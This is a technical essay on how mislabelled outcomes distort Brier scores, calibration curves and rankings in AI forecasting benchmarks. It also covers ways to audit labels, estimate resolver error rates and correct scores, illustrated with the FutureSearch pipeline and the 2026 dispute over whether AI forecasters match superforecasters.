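A wrong label changes a forecast's Brier score by 1 − 2|f − o|, where f is the forecast probability and o is the true outcome (0 or 1). This raises, and so worsens, the score if the forecast was on the right side of 50%, and improves it if the forecast was on the wrong side. Random label errors therefore tend to worsen the average score of a forecaster who is usually right, but errors on the questions the forecaster got wrong can improve it.

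Suppose a false news story leads the resolver to label 40 of 1,000 events as having happened when they did not. One system relies on the same kind of story when forecasting and gives these events a 90% probability. Another relies on official records and gives them 20%. With correct labels, the two systems' Brier scores on these questions would be 0.81 and 0.04, but with the wrong labels they are 0.01 and 0.64. Over the whole test, the errors improve the first system's average by 0.032 and worsen the second's by 0.024, so a 4% label error rate shifts the difference between their averages by 0.056.

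In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with the main physics-based forecast from the European weather centre, ECMWF. They scored forecasts of record heat against two reconstructions of the actual temperatures in 2022, ERA5 and HRES-fc0. Counting each place and time separately, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

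The forecasters' ranking depended on which reconstruction supplied the outcomes. Two AI models fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 clearly beat the physics-based forecast when scored against HRES-fc0. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based forecast had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. An AI model trained only on ERA5, which the researchers tested on 2020 data, came last against HRES-fc0 but clearly beat the physics-based forecast when scored against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of the data they learn from.

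They then scored the models against readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither of the first two models had trained directly. Both models' Brier scores for records were again better, by 7% and 10% at three days ahead. The advantage was therefore probably real, although HRES-fc0 had made it look larger than it was.

The equivalent risk for a forecasting benchmark is greatest when the same AI model writes the forecasts and resolves the questions, or when the forecaster and resolver rely on the same search engine. A model that tends to misread a certain kind of rule may do so in both roles. A benchmark can reduce the risk by using a resolver from a different developer, or by checking whether each model keeps its lead when another model resolves the questions.

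### The effect on a calibration curve

A calibration curve groups forecasts by probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. For a well-calibrated forecaster the points lie on the diagonal, because events given 10% happen 10% of the time. With wrong labels, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see this instead:

| Forecast | Share labelled YES, 4% flipped at random | Share labelled YES, one event in five missed |
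|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 72.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 79.2% |

If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's calibration curve rotates around its midpoint, and its slope falls from 1 to 1 − 2e. The forecaster then looks overconfident at both high and low probabilities. If some events that happened are labeled as not having happened, the curve falls below the diagonal, most of all at high probabilities, so the forecaster seems to overestimate how likely events are.

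If events given a 1% chance resolve YES 5% of the time, the calibration curve alone cannot show whether the forecaster is overconfident or the labels are wrong. If the labels are wrong, a developer who adjusts the model to match the curve will make it forecast 8.6% for events whose true chance is 5%. This will improve the model's measured score but make its forecasts less accurate.

The ends of the curve put an upper limit on the random flip rate e, since no group should have a share of YES labels much below e. If only 2% of a large group of questions are labeled YES, the random flip rate in that group is probably not above 2%. This test doesn't detect missed events, which lower the share of YES labels.

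### Subtracting the market's score

For market questions on its tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price m from the forecaster's own:

adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)² = (f − m)(f + m − 2o)

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. If a wrong label changes o from 0 to 1, the adjusted score changes by −2(f − m), and if it changes o from 1 to 0, by 2(f − m). The size of the change is twice the distance between the forecast and the price. For the unadjusted score, it is twice the distance between the forecast and 50%.

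These are the changes when an event did not happen but the label says YES. A positive change makes the score worse.

| Forecast | Market price | Change in Brier score | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | +0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 8% | +0.90 | +0.06 |
| 12% | 8% | +0.76 | −0.08 |
| 5% | 30% | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| 5% | 60% | +0.90 | +1.10 |

Adjusting a forecaster's score for the market's score cancels most of the effect of a wrong label when the two roughly agree, because the label worsens both scores by a similar amount. Dominus reports that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1. Without the adjustment, a wrong label on one of these questions would worsen a sensible forecaster's Brier score on that question by nearly a full point.

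The last row is an exception. The market gave the event a high probability, the forecaster correctly disagreed, and the resolver wrongly recorded YES. With the right label, this would have been one of the forecaster's best results. The wrong label worsens the adjusted score more than the plain Brier score. After the subtraction, wrong labels do the most harm to forecasters who often and rightly disagree with the market.

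A wrong label has almost no effect on the adjusted score of a system that copies the price. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point. If the benchmark subtracted the score of those prices, a wrong label would typically change GPT-4.5's adjusted score by 0.01. It actually subtracts the score of a price about ten days newer, so the true change depends on how far prices moved in between.

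Subtracting the price's score does not reduce the effect of a wrong label when two forecasters answer the same questions, because the same amount comes off both scores. The label still changes the gap between their scores on that question by twice the difference between their forecasts. Subtraction does help when they answer different questions. Suppose each forecaster answers 100 questions, and one set contains an extra wrong label on a question where the forecast was 5% and the price was 8%. The error might raise that forecaster's plain average by 0.009 but the adjusted average by only 0.0006.

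Traders may also account for resolution errors in their prices. If an event has a 5% chance and the resolver flips 4% of labels, the price that accounts for these errors is 8.6 cents. A forecaster who correctly says 5% then gets a Brier score that is worse than the market's by 0.0013 on average.

ForecastBench has no market price for dataset questions, so it estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general level and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's results. A wrong label makes a question look hard because nearly everyone does badly on it. If all the forecasters answered the question, then after the adjustment for difficulty, the wrong label changes each forecaster's score on it by about twice the distance between their forecast and the average forecast. The average forecast therefore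 serves as the baseline, as the market price does for market questions.

The adjustment does not stabilise the published index, because ForecastBench adds back an average difficulty that includes the effect of any wrong labels. This average rose by 36.9% between April and August 2026. Dominus shows that the rise lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Nothing suggests that wrong labels caused the rise, but a growing share of them would lower the index in the same way. Ferro warns that, for this reason, changes in the quality of observations can hide real changes in performance.

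### Correcting scores when the error rates are known

If the error rates are known, a benchmark can remove their average effect without finding a single wrong label. Ferro derived such a correction for weather forecasts, and Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, reached an equivalent formula from machine-learning research on noisy data. It works for any proper score S:

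- **If the label is NO:** [(1 − r₁)S(f, NO) − r₀S(f, YES)] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)
- **If the label is YES:** [(1 − r₀)S(f, YES) − r₁S(f, NO)] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

Each line takes the score for the recorded label, subtracts some of the score for the opposite one, and rescales the result. On average over the resolver's mistakes, the corrected score equals the score against the truth. In the example with 4% random flips, a forecast of 5% gets about −0.037 when the label is NO and 0.942 when it is YES. A single corrected score can be negative, which an ordinary Brier score cannot, but the average is

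0.96 × (−0.0366) + 0.04 × 0.9416 ≈ 0.0025

This is the true score. The same correction returns the score for the 15% forecast to 0.0225 and restores the gap to 0.020. In the table with false NOs, it restores the scores to 0.210 and 0.220 and ranks the better forecaster first again.

The correction makes scores noisier because it multiplies the difference between a question's YES score and its NO score by 1/(1 − r₀ − r₁). When both error rates are 4%, this factor is only 1.09. When both are 20%, it is 1.67, and a test needs up to 2.8 times as many questions to reach the same precision. If the two rates add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

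A benchmark that uses the Brier Index should correct the average Brier score for wrong labels before converting it to the index. The conversion takes a square root of the average, which leaves the ranking unchanged but does not preserve the averages that properness and the correction both depend on. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew a claim that the index is strictly proper.

Naveau and Bessac's correction instead averages the score over the possible true outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given the label. They prove that it has the same mean as Ferro's correction and no more variance, but their proof assumes a fixed forecast. A benchmark that applied the correction with the same probabilities for every question would penalise informed forecasters. In the earlier example of 1,000 events with a 5% chance and 2% of labels flipped, 49 of the 68 YES labels were correct, so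 the method would treat each as 72% likely to be a true YES. A forecaster who knew every true outcome would average about 0.029, worse than the 0.020 they would get with no correction. Ferro's correction would give them an average of zero.

Both methods require good estimates of the error rates. If the true flip rate is 4%, the corrected score gap between the forecasts of 5% and 15% is 0.016 when a builder assumes a rate of 2% and 0.030 when the builder assumes 8%. Overestimating the flip rate exaggerates the advantage of the more confident forecaster.

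Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. Their method uses reports chosen at random from those on the same question. It measures how often one report is YES, how often two are both YES, and how often three are all YES, then solves for the error rates that would produce those frequencies. It also requires knowing whether YES or NO is the more common true answer. A benchmark's operators could apply the method to the decisions of several resolvers, but the reports must be independent given the true answer. If three AI resolvers read the same mistaken article, they would agree with one another, and the method would underestimate their error rates.

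### When errors cluster on hard questions

The correction assumes that every question has the same error rates, or at least that errors are independent of the forecasts given the true outcome. Real label errors probably violate this assumption, because vague rules and missing data make questions hard to resolve and also make forecasters less certain.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy questions, each with a 10% chance of YES and a correct label. It also has 100 hard questions, half of which have wrong labels, so 5% of all labels are wrong. One forecaster correctly gives each easy question a 10% chance of YES, while another is overconfident and gives 2%. Both give each hard question 50%.

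| Score | Forecaster at 10% | Forecaster at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 0.1060 | 0.1118 |
| Against the labels | 0.1060 | 0.1118 |
| After correcting for a 5% flip rate | 0.0740 | 0.0734 |

A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the question is labeled, so the wrong labels do not change the scores. The correction still subtracts the penalty that wrong labels would add to confident forecasts, even though no forecaster incurred that penalty on the easy questions. It subtracts more from the overconfident forecaster's score, and because lower scores are better, that forecaster moves into first place.

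Errors can also cluster near thresholds. Wessel and colleagues had this problem with heat records, since a temperature just above the old record in one reconstruction can be just below it in the other. In close cases, like the earlier one about protests in Niger, a good forecaster will often give a probability near 50%.

They therefore used a method from Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, which lets the error rates vary with the forecast. They sorted forecasts into ten bands by probability and counted how often one reconstruction contradicted the other in each band each month. After this correction, the AI models scored better than the physics-based forecast, whichever reconstruction was treated as the truth. The corrected scores are still right on average, but they are no longer proper, so a forecaster could improve its score by reporting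 a probability other than its actual estimate. The method also becomes unreliable when 1 − r₀ − r₁ falls below 0.05.

Wessel and colleagues could estimate so many separate rates because they had two complete records covering hundreds of thousands of grid cells. A forecasting benchmark may have a few hundred resolved questions and no second set of labels. Its builders could at most estimate rates for a few broad groups, such as market questions and dataset questions, and they would have only a handful of known errors to base each estimate on. Finding and fixing the wrong labels is safer for a benchmark of that size than correcting the scores with a formula.

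## How builders audit labels and estimate the error rate

Few builders have measured how many of their labels are wrong. The most complete measurement comes from FutureSearch. According to its *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Resolving that many by hand is slow, so Bosse and colleagues had AI agents do it and then hired an expert to check a sample.

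### FutureSearch's pipeline

The pipeline began with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, plus notes on the expected revenue of large American companies. AI agents turned these into 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents rated each question on its quality, its ambiguity, and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The pipeline kept only questions with the top rating on all three, then removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the original set.

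The filter ran before the events, so it could not depend on the outcomes. But it selected questions that looked easy to resolve, so the error rate below applies to an unusually clean set. A builder who imports questions from a platform without such a filter should expect a different rate.

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved every question. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), and an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. When two of the three agents agreed, Opus sided with them 74% of the time. The final labels were 436 YES and 1,058 NO, with five annulments.

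The disagreements give a lower bound on the agents' average error rate, because when two agents give different answers, at least one is wrong. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, so they made at least 70 mistakes in 2,998 attempts, or 2.3%. Each of them disagreed with the third agent on at least 100 questions, which raises the lower bound for those pairs to 3.3%. The disagreements don't give an upper bound, because all three agents can make the same mistake.

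With AI help, the expert then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and disagreed with the pipeline on four. One question marked YES should have been NO, one marked NO should have been YES, and two marked YES or NO should have had no outcome. The slowest question took 55 minutes to resolve.

FutureSearch also asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions without resolving them. The forecasters rejected 25 as trivial and 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The published count of accepted questions is 122, but this must be a misprint for 112, which matches the published 75.2% and brings the total to 149.

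The 12 flawed questions are 8.1% of those rated, while the expert who resolved questions thought that only 3% needed annulling. Samples of this size can't establish that the two rates differ, but a difference would make sense because a question with a vague boundary still has a clear answer if the outcome is far from that boundary. Ratings made in advance therefore measure how well written the questions are, so builders can't use them to estimate the label error rate.

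### Why the resolvers made mistakes

Bosse and colleagues found that most current AI agents struggle with search forms, pages that load content only after a click, and long PDFs. The agents usually succeed anyway because most facts appear in several places, although they sometimes misread a second-hand report. The question about the US sanctions list failed because the answer was in a searchable government database and hardly anywhere else.

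The agents also treated a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had happened. This is reasonable for big events, since everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland. It is much less reasonable for a question such as whether Italy or the EU would publish a tender for an extension of an undersea cable to East Africa. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If a search would find a report of it 98% of the time, an empty search leaves a chance of less than 1% that it happened. If the search would find a report only half the time, the remaining chance is

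0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

An agent that answers NO in both cases will be right about the attack and wrong about nearly one tender in five.

The third weakness was that the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Opus. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini relying on Google's search snippets without checking whether the rules allow the source. The question about road-safety grants depended on what a web page had listed between two dates. Gemini looked at the current page, saw that it was last updated within that period, and answered the question.

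The prompt may have contributed. In the published version, the agent must resolve the question "to YES or NO", and the answer field allows only True or False. Annulment comes up only in the instructions for two other fields, where the agent argues for its answer and lists possible weaknesses in the argument. Opus annulled some questions anyway, so the prompt is probably not the whole explanation, but annulment would be easy to add as a third answer.

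Using three copies of one model made this worse. If all three tend not to annul questions, they agree, and a question that should be annulled never reaches the tiebreaker. A builder can reduce the problem by using another developer's model as one of the first three resolvers.

### What 100 checks can show

Four errors in 100 checks suggest an error rate of 4%, but Bosse and colleagues report 4.9%. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the check. Its effect on the average is the same as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label:

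(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or between 24 and 147 wrong labels among the 1,499. The prior gives too much weight to high error rates, since nobody seriously expected half the labels to be wrong, but with 100 checks it changes the estimate by less than a percentage point.

The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, and it assumes that the expert was always right. If the expert got a correctly labelled question wrong, that would look like a pipeline error. Because the expert used AI tools, the expert and the pipeline might also share some mistakes, which the audit would miss. A second person could fix the first problem by settling the four disagreements, which would take about an hour.

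The sample provides even less information about the direction of the errors, which can determine a ranking (see the previous section). If the sample resembled the full set, about 29 of the 100 events happened, and the pipeline recorded one of them as NO. With the same kind of prior, the true share of events that happened but were recorded as NO could be between about 1% and 17%.

To estimate an error rate e to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a builder needs about

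n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

checks. The table applies this to an error rate of 4%, at 13 minutes per check. The two right-hand columns are for a builder who only wants to know the rate in these 1,499 questions, rather than the rate for every question the pipeline might produce. Each check then also reduces the number of labels still in doubt.

| Margin | Checks, any number of questions | Hours | Checks, these 1,499 only | Hours |
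|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 points | 92 | 20 | 87 | 19 |
| ±2 points | 369 | 80 | 296 | 64 |
| ±1 point | 1,475 | 320 | 744 | 161 |
| ±0.5 points | 5,901 | 1,279 | 1,196 | 259 |

FutureSearch's 100 checks show that the error rate is probably below 10%, but they are too few to distinguish 2% from 6%. Estimating the rate to within a percentage point makes little sense for a set of this size, because checking every question would take only about twice as long (325 hours) and would also let the builder correct the errors.

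Finding no errors in a sample of labels doesn't rule out errors in the rest. If 3% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no wrong labels about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a builder would have to check 299 labels without finding an error, which takes 65 hours at about 13 minutes per label.

### Checking disputed questions more heavily

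Errors are probably much more common among the 131 disputed questions than among the 1,368 on which the three agents agreed. A builder can use this by checking a larger share of the disputed ones, and then weighting each group by its true size. If d is the error rate found among disputed questions and u the rate among the others,

label error rate = (131/1,499) × d + (1,368/1,499) × u

Bosse and colleagues don't report how many of their four errors were on disputed questions, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the builder checks 27 disputed questions and finds eight wrong labels, then checks 73 of the others and finds one. Nine errors in 100 checks might suggest a rate of 9%, but the weighted estimate is

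0.087 × 8/27 + 0.913 × 1/73 ≈ 3.8%

If the true rates are 30% and 1.5%, this split gives a margin of error of about ±3.0 points, compared with ±3.8 for 100 checks chosen at random. A random sample would need nearly 170 checks to match that margin.

The gain is larger when the aim is to repair the labels. At those rates the set contains about 60 wrong labels, 39 of them on disputed questions. Checking all 131 disputed questions takes 28 hours and finds those 39. The other 21 are spread across the questions on which the agents agreed, and finding them all would take another 296 hours. Most builders would have time to check the disputed questions. They should still check a random sample of the undisputed ones, because otherwise they can't know whether 21 or 100 errors remain.

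The weights are easy to get wrong. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a forecasting system on past questions and checked how often its search results had leaked later information. An AI judge flagged 236 of 4,411 results, or 5.35%. People then reviewed 502 results, including 81 that the judge had flagged. They found leaks in 16 of those 81 and in nine of the other 421.

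From this, Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of all results contained a leak. They assume that the judge catches 64% of leaks, because it caught 16 of the 25 in the sample. But flagged results were three times as common in the sample as in the full set, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. If both came from the same pool of results, the weighted estimate is

5.35% × 16/81 + 94.65% × 9/421 ≈ 3.1%

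or nearly twice the published figure. The same mistake in a label audit would hide about half of the errors.

### Looking up the answers a second time

A cheaper audit has a second AI system resolve each question, and drops the question if the two answers differ. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* on questions generated from news articles. An AI model wrote questions that an article answered, then changed details to produce variants. For instance, it turned a question about Tesla upgrading its cars' software in China into one about Ford in the United States. This expanded the set from 221 questions to 4,763.

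The researchers then had Perplexity, an AI search service, look up the answers. They discarded a question if Perplexity could not resolve it or if its answer contradicted the article. This removed 2,095 questions, or 44%.

The second lookup audited the labels only for the questions based directly on articles, because only those already had an answer. For the variants, Perplexity's answer became the label. Paleka and colleagues put Perplexity's accuracy above 95% on the article-based questions, and attribute half of the discrepancies to contradictory information online. Its accuracy on the variants could well be lower, since a journalist had written about Tesla's upgrade but perhaps nobody had written about Ford's. Because of the remaining doubt about the labels, the researchers chose the Brier score over the log score.

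Comparing each label with a second lookup and discarding the mismatches works well if the two make mistakes independently. Suppose 4% of the original labels are wrong and the second lookup is wrong 5% of the time. Discarding the mismatches removes 8.6% of the questions and cuts the error rate among the rest to about 0.2%, although more than half of the discarded questions had a correct label. If both answers come from the same misleading web pages, they may both be wrong on, say, 2% of questions, and the error rate then falls only to 2.1%.

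Discarding questions that the second system can't resolve may also change the mix of answers. One printed variant asks whether Pakistan would report a successful winter season for wheat and sugarcane by August 2024, and under its rules it resolves NO if there is not enough data. When Perplexity finds no data, the correct label may therefore be NO, but the procedure discards the question.

The same question also has contradictory rules, which no lookup can fix. They first count yields that match the five-year average as a success, then define success as production at least 5% above that average. If the harvest was 2% above average, the rules would support either answer, even though two resolvers could agree on one.

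### Why a confident miss is weak evidence

Builders of ordinary benchmarks can use the models under test to help find errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave the questions from 15 established benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the stored answer. In a sample of 300 school arithmetic problems from a benchmark called SVAMP, they removed 27 badly written questions and corrected the answers to three more. One problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer was 2. They note that their counts are lower bounds, because they did not inspect questions on which every model matched a wrong stored answer.

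The method works because a good model hardly ever fails at school arithmetic, so a mismatch is suspicious, and because the inspector can work out the answer from the question alone. Neither is true of forecasting. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability f and the label says YES, the chance that the label is wrong is

e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f]

where e is the share of labels flipped at random. With e = 2%, the results are:

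| Forecast | Chance that a YES label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 8% |

Only extreme forecasts give strong evidence, but they are also the most likely to be overconfident. If events that a model gives a 0.1% chance happen 2% of the time, the figure in the first row drops from 95% to 50%.

Auditing only the questions a model appears to miss also favours that model. Suppose two systems each give 90% to the side they favour and are right on 80% of questions, independently of each other, and the resolver mislabels 40 of 1,000 questions. System A was right on 32 of those 40, which now look like misses, and wrong on the other eight, which now look like successes. If the builder checks all of A's apparent misses, they correct the 32 errors that hurt A and leave the eight that help it. System B was right on about six of those eight, so they mostly hurt B.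 The two systems had the same expected score before the audit, but A now leads by about 0.010 Brier points.

Checking the misses of every system on the leaderboard makes the audit fairer, but on nearly every forecasting question at least one system gives the recorded outcome a probability below 50%, so the builder has to check almost everything. Builders can avoid the problem by checking the questions on which resolvers disagree, provided that the resolvers never see the forecasts.

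### Late price reversals and disputes

A market price recorded after the event but before the ruling can be better evidence about a label than a forecast. Suppose a football match ends at nine in the evening, a YES share still costs 98 cents at ten, and the market resolves NO the next morning. The traders had already seen the result, so it was the ruling that surprised them. If the price had instead collapsed at five to nine, a late goal would be the obvious explanation.

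To use this test, an auditor needs to know when the event happened, when the platform ruled, and how the price moved in between. The platform's listed closing time isn't accurate enough, since it can be days off. Even a price collapse after the ruling does not prove the ruling was wrong, because the traders may have overlooked a clause in the rules. In the Kalshi market on executive orders, for example, the order in the news had come a day too early to count.

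Formal disputes are also useful, because a challenge to a proposed answer on Polymarket shows that someone cared enough to argue for another reading of the rules. But traders who have lost money have a reason to challenge correct rulings too, and a wrong ruling in a market with few traders may go unchallenged. Builders should therefore treat a reversal or a dispute as a reason to check a question, and change the label only after reading the rules and the evidence.

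Using market prices to choose which questions to audit favors the market, just as using a model's misses favors that model. The builder corrects mistaken rulings that surprised traders but leaves those that happened to match the price. This makes the market harder to beat in a benchmark that compares models with market prices. The builder can estimate the size of the effect by auditing a random sample of the other questions.

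### Finding corrections after publication

The simplest check after labels are stored is to download the platform's records again and compare the two. This finds copying errors and rulings that the platform has since reversed. Metaculus administrators, for example, can reverse a ruling. A script can compare thousands of labels in minutes. A backtest needs somebody to run this check, unlike a live benchmark that updates every night.

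ForecastBench keeps enough history for outsiders to look for corrected labels. Reversing the label of a market question on the tournament leaderboard would change the question's difficulty estimate, unless the market price was exactly 50%. Dominus found no changes in these estimates over five days in August 2026, so ForecastBench probably reversed none of these labels. Five days is too short to show much about how often reversals happen, but the same comparison across all the stored files would list every reversal.

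Researchers who reuse a benchmark can also find that its labels have changed. Alur and colleagues tested their system on two versions of ForecastBench's 2024 round, the original with 498 questions and a snapshot from 14 August 2025 with 602.

| Forecaster | Brier score, 498 questions | Brier score, 602 questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 |
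| OpenAI's o3 | 0.1221 | 0.1262 |
| Public survey | 0.1451 | 0.1510 |

Everyone's score got worse between the two versions and the order stayed the same, but the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters grew from 0.0034 to 0.0053. The additional questions probably explain most of this, but the averages can't separate their effect from that of any corrected labels. Separating them would require comparing the two versions question by question, which is also how a researcher would find a wrong outcome. Alur and colleagues focus their auditing on leaks from search results and treat the recorded outcomes as the ground truth.

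*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes its labels easier to check by using questions from particular ForecastBench rounds and including only those resolved by 10 April 2026. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the labels as they stood on that day. The cutoff favours questions that resolve early, but readers can see that it was applied.

### What to publish with each label

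A label is much easier to audit if the builder publishes a short record with it. The June 2025 payroll figure, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics revised from a gain to a loss, shows what the record might contain.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and rule | Were there more US payroll jobs in June 2025 than in May, by the latest estimate? |
| Label | NO |
| Settling date | The day of the September 2025 report |
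| Label version | 2, replacing a YES from July |
| Reason for the change | The Bureau revised +14,000 to −13,000 |
| Evidence | Archived copy of the report |
| Resolver | Script, person, or AI model with its prompt |
| Human check | None, or the date and result |

Auditors should use archived copies as evidence because web pages change. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cut-off of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. An auditor who follows an ordinary link a year later can also see newer data and change a correct label to a wrong one.

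When AI agents resolve the questions, the builder can also publish their reasoning. FutureSearch's prompt requires each agent to list every link and Google search it used and to identify the weakest step in its argument. With those notes, a reader could quickly see that an agent had resolved the sanctions question without opening the database.

Builders should list excluded questions separately, with a reason for each. Paleka and colleagues give one total for the questions they discarded, which combines those that Perplexity could not resolve with those where its answer contradicted the article. These should be counted separately because contradictions help estimate the error rate of the original labels, while unresolvable questions show how much discarding them may have shifted the mix of answers.

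Scores also need version labels. Bastani and colleagues refer readers to a public changelog for changes to ForecastBench, such as the 50-day wait before a new model joins the leaderboard. But Dominus found that the leaderboard file switched on 4 March 2026 from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the Brier Index, where higher is better, without any change to the column names. A new column name would have prevented a script from reading the whole file as one series and reporting an enormous change in accuracy.

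Finally, builders should release the outcomes and forecasts for individual questions so that readers can recalculate the averages. Alur and colleagues report the market's Brier score on the same 76 questions as 0.0965 in one table and 0.0956 in another. The difference is small and looks like two swapped digits, but readers can't tell which number is right without the data for each question.

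## How much error published comparisons can bear

The day before the November 2026 midterm elections, superforecasters and Polymarket both had probabilities for 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Those scores depend on Mary Peltola winning in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

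The Alaska label alone changes the superforecasters' lead from 0.015 to 0.022. Reversing a label shifts the gap between two average Brier scores by twice the difference between the forecasts, divided by the number of questions. The published scores imply that the two Alaska forecasts were about 5.6 percentage points apart, so the shift is 2 × 0.056 / 16 = 0.007. In Ohio, the superforecasters gave the winner 85% and Polymarket gave 74%, so a wrong label there would have reduced the lead to about 0.001. Errors are unlikely for Senate results but more likely for most benchmark questions, which are more obscure.

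The table applies this arithmetic to ForecastBench and FutureSearch, and applies a log-score version of it to Metaculus. It shows the worst case, in which every wrong label helped the leader. The gaps between the forecasts are assumptions.

| Comparison | Lead | Questions | Assumed forecasts | Wrong labels that erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters over the market, ForecastBench | 0.0173 | 57 | 10 points apart | 5 (9%) |
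| Professionals over bots, Metaculus, summer 2026 | 0.26 points | About 100 (assumed) | 97% and 90% | 1 (1%) |
| Professionals over bots, Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 points | 93 | 97% and 90% | 15 (16%) |
| GPT-5 over GPT-5 Mini, FutureSearch | 0.006 | 1,494 | 10 points apart | 45 (3%) |

### The 2026 parity dispute

The top AI system in the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report came from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute concluded that the results were more consistent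 with parity than with an AI lead. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, citing the institute's report and the Metaculus Cup to claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human baseline still dates from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. It also objects that some market questions are really about data series, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Those questions may be a poor test of judgement, but their labels are probably more reliable because nobody has to interpret a word like "perform".

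AI systems overtook the superforecasters on market questions over the summer. In April, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed them on 29 June, and on 11 August Cassi's system led by 76.6 to 75.6. In Brier scores, the superforecasters were ahead by 0.020 in April and behind by 0.005 in August.

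The superforecasters' lead over the market price is easier to test because both were scored on the same 57 resolved questions. Their average Brier scores were 0.0830 and 0.1003. If their forecasts on a question differed by ten percentage points, a wrong label would change the lead by 2 × 0.10 / 57 ≈ 0.0035, so five such errors in the superforecasters' favour would account for the whole lead. If the forecasts differed by 30 points, two errors would be enough.

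The ten-point difference between forecasts is an assumption, but the published 95% interval for the lead, 0.0016 to 0.0354, suggests that it is about right. An interval that wide implies that the gap between the two Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across questions. On each question, the gap equals the difference between the forecasts multiplied by the sum of their two misses. That sum was typically about 0.6, and dividing 0.065 by 0.6 gives a typical difference of 11 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the forecasters disagreed about equally on easy and hard questions.

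Random errors are very unlikely to have produced the superforecasters' lead. Suppose that 4% of labels are wrong and that each error is as likely to help the market as the superforecasters. The 57 labels would then contain about two errors, and the chance that errors helping the superforecasters outnumber those helping the market by at least five is about 0.2%. Five errors in one direction would need a common cause. For example, a resolver might often miss events that happened, on questions where the superforecasters had usually given lower probabilities than the market.

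The claim that the lead is statistically significant is easier to overturn. The interval excludes zero by only 0.0016, so correcting one wrong label on a question with a five-point difference could make it include zero. Dominus also found that neither the superforecasters nor Cassi's system demonstrably beat the market after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once.

The order of Cassi's system and the superforecasters is even easier to reverse. On 11 August, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a gap of 0.0047. A single wrong label among the superforecasters' 57 could account for that gap if their forecast on that question was at least 14 points from the market price. Any claim about which ranks first on market questions therefore depends on all 57 labels being right. Rechecking them would take one person about 12 hours, at the 13 minutes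 per question that FutureSearch's expert needed.

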